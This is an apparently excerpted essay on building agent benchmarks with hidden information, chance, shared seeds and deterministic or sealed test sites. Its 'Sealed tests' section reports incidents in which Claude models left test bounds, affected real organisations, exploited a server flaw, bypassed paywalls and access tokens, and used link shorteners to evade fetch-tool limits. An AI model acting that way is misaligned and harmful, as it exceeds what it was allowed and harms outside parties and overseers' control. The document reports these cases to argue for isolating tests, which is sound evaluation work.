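The unstated goal counts as hidden information. A change during the run also counts as hidden information if it happens the same way every time, and as chance if it doesn't. These figures compare different cases rather than the same case with and without a factor, so the harder cases may also have been longer or more complicated in other ways. The two factors that involve a change during the run also appear in relatively few cases.

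Long and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in a model's scores between cases the complexity factors could explain, compared with the subject area of the task, such as email or travel. Because these two sets of labels overlap, the researchers divided the credit using Shapley shares, which average how much each set adds when it enters the calculation first and when it enters second.

| Group of models | Subject area | Complexity factors | Unexplained |
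|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring five | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Middle six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Lowest-scoring six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

Complexity explains more of the variation in case scores than subject area does for the stronger models, but not for the weakest. Even random labels would explain some of the variation. In an ordinary regression with about 130 cases, ten random subject areas would explain roughly 7% and six random yes-or-no factors about 5%. After allowing for this, subject area hardly matters for the strongest models, and complexity explains perhaps an eighth of the variation. Complexity also includes work that spans several services, so hidden information and change account for only part of that eighth. At least some of the unexplained variation is luck, because each case score is an average of only three runs.

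Willingness to act also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 came ninth, and Long and colleagues report that it sometimes identified the right action but stopped before sending an email or submitting a form. The test counts this as a failure, though an employer might prefer an assistant that asks first.

The services in LiveClawBench are realistic imitations, and nobody has compared models' scores with their performance for real users. The results can therefore suggest which conditions make work harder, but not how well the scores predict performance in an office.

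### Real work in late 2026

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The evaluators judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This does not mean they completed 65% of the tasks, since a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be unusable.

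The following month, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Leading the index therefore did not guarantee acceptable work. The index could still rank the models correctly, because even the best available model can fall short of the standard.

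Hidden information is a plausible cause. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather background that a member of staff would already know or could get by asking a colleague, much like the maintainers' knowledge in METR's experiment. But Hong and colleagues give three other general reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of useful work:

- Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a model matches a person.
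- Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and many parts of a job are not.
- Developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks themselves, as a school might coach its pupils for an exam.

All three would produce a gap even if the models could see everything relevant and nothing happened by chance. Colleagues also grade partly on taste, especially in graphic design, which an automatic check would not measure.

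Epoch could measure how much of the failure comes from missing background by running each task again with everything an experienced employee knows written into the instructions. If the models still produced a poor chart or an impractical research plan, a benchmark with more hidden information would not have predicted the failure any better.

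## Designing tests with hidden information and chance

Hiding more information improves a test only if the same things are hidden in the work. A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds learns little from seeing it search a dark maze, even though the maze and the refund desk are both partially observable. An evaluator should therefore start from the job:

1. List what the agent won't know and what will vary. In the shop, customers leave out their order numbers, the payment service times out, and the stock count is a few minutes old.
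2. Choose a way to reproduce each item, such as a simulated customer who gives the order number only when asked.
3. Check that each addition affects scores, and for the intended reason.
4. Set its frequency and severity from the shop's own records.
5. Run the agents often enough to tell them apart, and report the number of tasks, seeds and runs behind each score.

Tao and colleagues, who built a set of test tasks called POBAX, sort common forms of partial observability into eight categories. These can serve as a checklist for step 1, where it is easy to leave things out.

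| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Balancing a pole with random errors in the measurements |
| Blocked view | A maze whose walls hide what lies beyond |
| Objects in an unknown state | Rocks that may be valuable or worthless |
| Unknown location | A robot that has to work out where it is |
| Missing position or speed | A walking robot that senses how fast its joints move but not where they are |
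| Unknown opponents | A game against players with unfamiliar strategies |
| Changes between episodes | A maze with a new start and goal each time |
| Long random sequences | Repeating a shuffled deck of cards backwards |

POBAX leaves out opponents, which other benchmarks cover, and card sequences, which mainly test the length of an agent's memory. Its categories come from research on games and robots, so an office test needs others, such as a customer who misremembers a date or a colleague who knows the missing fact.

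### Ways to add hidden information and chance

| Method | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted view | Remembering, and looking for what is out of sight | The hidden part may be irrelevant or may leak through another channel |
| Delayed or noisy readings | Combining readings, and checking old ones before relying on them | The noise may be harmless, or may only lower the best achievable score |
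| Newly generated instances | Responding to the situation instead of repeating a memorised solution | Agents can learn the generator's habits |
| Random action effects | Noticing that an action failed and recovering | Every failure may be trivial to repair, or none may be repairable |
| Simulated users | Asking, explaining and guiding | The user may volunteer too much or contradict the task |
| Injected faults | Detecting bad results and finding another way | The task may become impossible, or the mix of faults unrealistic |

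The same method can test very different skills. Tao and colleagues note that in pole-balancing tasks with random measurement errors, agents without memory already do well, so the noise reveals little. Their rock-collecting task uses noise better. A rover can test a rock from anywhere, and the reading is correct with probability

½ × (1 + 2^(−d/D))

where d is the distance to the rock and D is the greatest distance possible in the area. The sensor is always right next to the rock and right 75% of the time from the far corner. The rover therefore has to decide whether a better reading is worth the drive, much as the agent in the tiger problem decides whether to listen again.

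Random action effects need the same care. Sticky actions suit video games because a player can usually recover from a delay of a frame or two. In the refund test, a payment request that fails with a clear message mainly tests whether the agent tries again. A request that succeeds but returns a timeout is a harder test, because an agent that repeats it without checking whether the first payment went through pays the customer twice.

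### An agent that can't observe should fail

An evaluator can check whether a test requires observation by trying to get an agent to succeed without it. For agents that learn by trial and error, this means training one without observations, as Ellis and colleagues did in StarCraft. For a language-model agent, the evaluator can record the actions from a successful run and replay them in other runs. If the replayed actions keep succeeding, the test doesn't require the agent to respond to what it observes.

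An agent can also pass by using only what it sees at the moment. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 types of neural network, 11 of them with some form of memory, on 15 partially observable tasks in more than 1,700 training runs. The plain network without memory scored highest on almost all of the maze tasks, even though the agent sees only the neighbouring squares in a maze and should benefit from remembering where it has been.

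Morad and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to follow walls. An agent that keeps a wall on one side will eventually cover any maze that has no loops, and a little randomness in its choices can get it out of a loop. The test hides most of the maze's layout, as it should, but the agent doesn't need to remember any of the layout.

Morad and colleagues also tested a network that has no memory but knows how many steps have passed. It nearly solved the easy version of a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and senses speeds but not positions. This surprised them, because the step count is not enough to work out the positions. They recommend including such a network in every comparison of memory methods, since it takes few resources to run and can expose a test that rewards good timing.

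### More information should help

The opposite check is to give an agent some of the hidden state. Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, when everything else is roughly equal. The difference in performance is the most that better memory could be expected to add.

POBAX's simplest task shows how the measure works. At the start of a corridor, a sign indicates whether the reward will be up or down at the far end. The agent then walks to the junction and turns. It scores 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. Without memory it has to guess, which averages 1.95. With the sign still visible at the junction, it scores 4 every time. An agent that remembers the sign can also score 4, so in this task memory can close the whole gap. (These figures ignore discounting.)

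Tao and colleagues trained three kinds of agent with memory on all the POBAX tasks, with 30 seeds each. All three scored above an agent without memory that saw the same observations, and below an agent with more information. The researchers selected tasks and training settings that produced a gap in scores, so the gap is not an independent finding. In Crafter, a survival game, they created it by hiding the player's inventory. This change makes the game a better test of memory but doesn't make it more like any real task.

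POPGym and POBAX disagree about whether memory helps in Battleship. POPGym found no noticeable benefit and suggests that the training algorithm may be the reason, since all its networks ended with nearly the same score. POBAX used the same algorithm and found a clear benefit. It attributes the difference to tuning, because it searched for good training settings while many earlier studies kept the defaults.

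The rules also differ, which makes the results harder to compare. POPGym lets the player fire at the same square twice and deducts points for it, while POBAX blocks repeated shots. An agent in POBAX still has to remember where its hits and misses were to work out where the ships are. Under either set of rules, finding no gap doesn't prove that the hidden information is useless, because the agents may have failed to learn how to use it.

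The check is easier with a language-model agent, because the evaluator can add the hidden facts to the prompt without any new training. If the refund agent does no better when the prompt includes the order number, the test was hard for some other reason.

### The best achievable score should have known limits

The evaluator also needs to know how well the best possible agent could do. For POBAX's version of Battleship, Tao and colleagues calculated the average score of a policy that tracks the probability of a ship on each square and fires accordingly. This is a much fairer target than the score of a player who can see the ships. POPGym scales the total reward in every task to lie between −1 and 1, but Morad and colleagues note that in some tasks, including Battleship, even a perfect player averages less than 1.

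The best achievable score can't be calculated this way for most office tasks, but human performance can provide a lower bound. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues gave people three minutes for each of the 112 tasks in their web benchmark and no prior information about the sites. The participants succeeded 96% of the time, so the best achievable score is at least 96%. The best model in the main comparison in 2025 reached 41%, so hidden information did not make most of its failures unavoidable.

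### Setting frequencies from real records

Two services with the same failure rate can make very different tests. Suppose a refund takes six calls to a payment service that fails on 10% of calls. If the failures are independent, 53% of refunds go through without a failed call (0.9⁶). If the service is instead down for the whole of one refund in ten and works otherwise, 90% go through. Allowing one retry after each failed call raises the success rate to 94% when failures are independent, but leaves it at 90% when they come from outages.

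Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give the general formula. If s is the condition of the service during one session and δᵢ(s) is the probability that step i succeeds in that condition, then

probability of completing k steps = average over s of δ₁(s) × δ₂(s) × … × δₖ(s)

An evaluator who knows only the average failure rate can't tell which case applies. The records have to show when failures happened and how long they lasted, as well as how many there were.

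Records can be biased by what people choose to report. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of tool faults on developers' reports, and most of those faults were permanent. People rarely report a fault that disappears on the second try, so temporary faults are probably more common in use than in these reports. A log of every call would be a better source. Measurements taken elsewhere can also mislead. Kadian and colleagues' simulator predicted a robot's results better without the movement noise that other researchers had measured.

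Simulated customers also need to be compared with real ones. The evaluator can use old records to count how often real customers leave out the order number, change their minds or give a wrong date, and then adjust the simulated customers until the rates match. Some differences will remain, because people may write differently to an agent than they did to the staff in those records.

A test can include faults more often than they occur in the real job. If faults affect 4% of real refunds, a realistic test of 100 tasks would contain about four, too few to measure how well the agent handles them. The evaluator can instead put faults in half of the tasks and reweight the results to match the real rate. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of normal tasks and 45% of faulty ones. Its raw average is 70%, but its expected success rate in the shop is 0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 45% = 93%. The rates for normal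 and faulty tasks are worth publishing alongside the 93%, because a shop with more faults can use them to calculate its own expected rate.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks and seeds

Two agents are easier to compare if they face the same tasks under the same conditions. Suppose one succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and the other on 50. If they took separate tests of 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be

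√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 100) = 7.0 points

The 10-point difference is then only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. If both take the same test, a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. With a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard error becomes

√((0.24 + 0.25 − 2ρ × √(0.24 × 0.25)) / 100)

At ρ = 0.6 this is 4.4 points, and the difference is 2.3 standard errors. Reaching the same precision with separate tests would take about 250 tasks per agent. The results behind such a correlation would look roughly like this:

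| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 45 tasks | 15 tasks |
| First agent fails | 5 tasks | 35 tasks |

Only the 20 tasks on which the agents differ help to rank them, and the first agent won 15 of those. Evaluators should publish results for each task, because readers can't calculate the correlation between the agents' results from the two totals alone.

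When chance affects the results, running both agents with the same seeds raises the correlation between them further. Suppose all tasks are equally hard, but each run has a 50% chance of an outage. The first agent succeeds 90% of the time without an outage and 30% with one, and the second succeeds 80% and 20% of the time, so their averages are again 60% and 50%. If outages occur independently for each agent, their results are uncorrelated and the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points. Sharing seeds, so that both agents have outages on the same tasks, raises the correlation to 0.37 and lowers the standard error to 5.6 points.

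The evaluator should use many seeds and keep them secret, so that no agent can practise with them. If only the average score matters and the total number of runs is fixed, adding tasks is better than repeating them. Measuring pass^k still requires repeated runs of each task.

The cost is modest for many software tests. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks for about $40,000. At that average cost, two agents could attempt 100 tasks 20 times each for roughly $7,400. It also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. Alternating runs of the two agents over the same period makes it less likely that a change in the service will favour one of them.

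### Tying random draws to events

Giving two agents the same seed does not guarantee them the same luck. Most simulators draw random numbers from a single list, in order. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.05, 0.48, and a robot's wheels slip whenever the number is below 0.1. The wheels then slip on whichever move uses the second number, which may be a different move for each agent.

- The first robot moves at once. It uses 0.62 for its first move, which works, and 0.05 for its second, which slips.
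- The second robot takes a sensor reading before it moves, and the simulator uses 0.62 for the error in the reading. Its first move gets 0.05 and slips.

One extra action puts the two robots one place apart in the list for the rest of the episode, so they face different slips and lose most of the benefit of a shared seed.

The solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "first attempt to move east from square 3". A hash function can do this because it always turns the same seed and label into the same random-looking number. Both robots then get the same result for the same move, however many readings they take. The label has to include the attempt number. Otherwise a robot that slipped once would get the same number each time it tried again, and would stay stuck on that square.

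The choice of label matters most with injected faults. If the fifth tool call always fails, that call may be a harmless lookup for a careful agent but the payment for a hasty one. Making the first payment request fail gives both agents the same problem, and so does an outage at a fixed time if they work at similar speeds. Simulated customers are harder to control because their replies depend on what the agent says. The evaluator can still decide before the conversation what the customer knows, what they will withhold and whether they will change their mind, and leave only the wording to chance.

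### The case for deterministic tests

For REAL, Garg and colleagues built copies of 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. To remove chance, they fixed all prices, messages and availability and locked the dates and time zones. They also removed logins and CAPTCHAs. An agent works in an ordinary browser, and a program compares the site's stored data before and after the task.

If a test runs on a controlled site that behaves the same way every time, another team can repeat it under identical conditions. This is impossible on a live site that changes its prices and layout. The evaluator can also set up situations that they can't create on a live site, such as an item being out of stock. Failures are easier to diagnose too. In one case, the agent had to buy two items, but it clicked the wrong button for the second and checked out with only one in the cart. Because the site's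 behavior doesn't vary, the evaluator can rule out a glitch and conclude that the agent didn't check the cart.

A deterministic test can still hide information from the agent. Garg and colleagues describe their sites as a POMDP with deterministic transitions. The agent sees only one page at a time and has to find the rest. But because the transitions are deterministic and each task starts from the same state, some fixed list of clicks completes the task on every run. The sites are public, so a developer could train an agent on the test tasks. A high score is good evidence of skill only if the tasks are new to the agent.

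Removing chance from the sites does not make the scores exact either. The top two models in the main comparison solved 46 and 43 of the 112 tasks, a difference that could easily come from the choice of tasks or the models' own sampling.

### Making the world deterministic instead

Ding and Wang, who work at the e-commerce company Alibaba, argue that services for agents should give stable answers, rank results faithfully, allow independent checks and respond within a stated time. Shopping sites shuffle search results, personalise prices and respond at unpredictable speeds. People tolerate this, but an agent has to get through many steps in a row. In Ding and Wang's example, an agent finds suppliers, compares them, asks about changes to the product, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, the whole purchase works 53% of the time, and at 80%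 per step it works 26% of the time.

If services changed in this way, deterministic tests would become more realistic. But Ding and Wang use "determinism" to mean something closer to reliability. Their δ is the probability that a response is correct, and they note that a service that always returns the same wrong answer has a δ of 0. That service is deterministic by the usual definition. Their argument therefore supports making services correct and predictable, but it has little bearing on whether a test should leave out the failures that services have today.

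They also claim that improving the environment brings exponential gains while making agents more robust brings at most linear ones. The formula doesn't support this, because both improvements compound over the chain. If the agent detects and repairs half of the failures, a step that worked 90% of the time works 95% of the time, and the six-step purchase succeeds 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Raising the service's own reliability to 95% has the same effect.

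Ding and Wang reply that retries are limited by time and cost, and that a fixed number of them runs out on a long task. This is true, but with just two retries in total, usable at any of the six steps, the purchase succeeds 96% of the time if failures are independent. Retries help much less when a failure lasts, looks like a success or can't be undone. Better services would help most in those cases, which are also where an evaluator most needs to know how the agent behaves.

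### Sealed tests

Safety is another reason for evaluators to avoid the live web. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

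Problems also arose outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. The company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (October 2026).

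An agent that has been told it is offline may still have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Evaluators should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each set of runs, and block outgoing traffic at a point the agent can't control.

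These incidents are a strong argument for sealed tests, but not for deterministic ones. A private copy of a website can have random outages, changing stock and forgetful customers, all of which the evaluator can reproduce from a seed. However, sealed tests can miss some behaviour. In some of the October cases, Claude used public link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Evaluators using a sealed copy of the web would see that behaviour only if the copy's designers had thought to include such a service.

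### Using both kinds of test

REAL already contains the switches for a combined approach. Its settings can slow a site down, hide the labels that help software read a page, or make a ride-booking site fail to find a driver. An evaluator could add one more setting and run each booking task in three versions:

| Version | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| No faults | The agent can't do the basic task |
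| The first search for a driver always fails | It doesn't notice the fault or doesn't try again |
| Searches fail at random, at the rate in real records | It can't handle faults that vary in number and timing |

The version without faults should come first, because an agent that can't book a ride on a working site will reveal little about how it handles a broken one. This version is also the best for checking whether an update has damaged an existing skill. The fixed fault makes failures easy to diagnose, but developers can train an agent to expect it. The random version is harder to memorise and gives a better estimate of performance in use, but it requires more runs. If the setting makes every search fail, no agent can book a ride, and the correct result is for the agent to report that the booking didn't go through.

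None of these versions includes the logins and CAPTCHAs that Garg and colleagues removed. An agent meant for real websites still needs a small live trial, with the site owners' permission and a person who approves each payment or message before it goes out.
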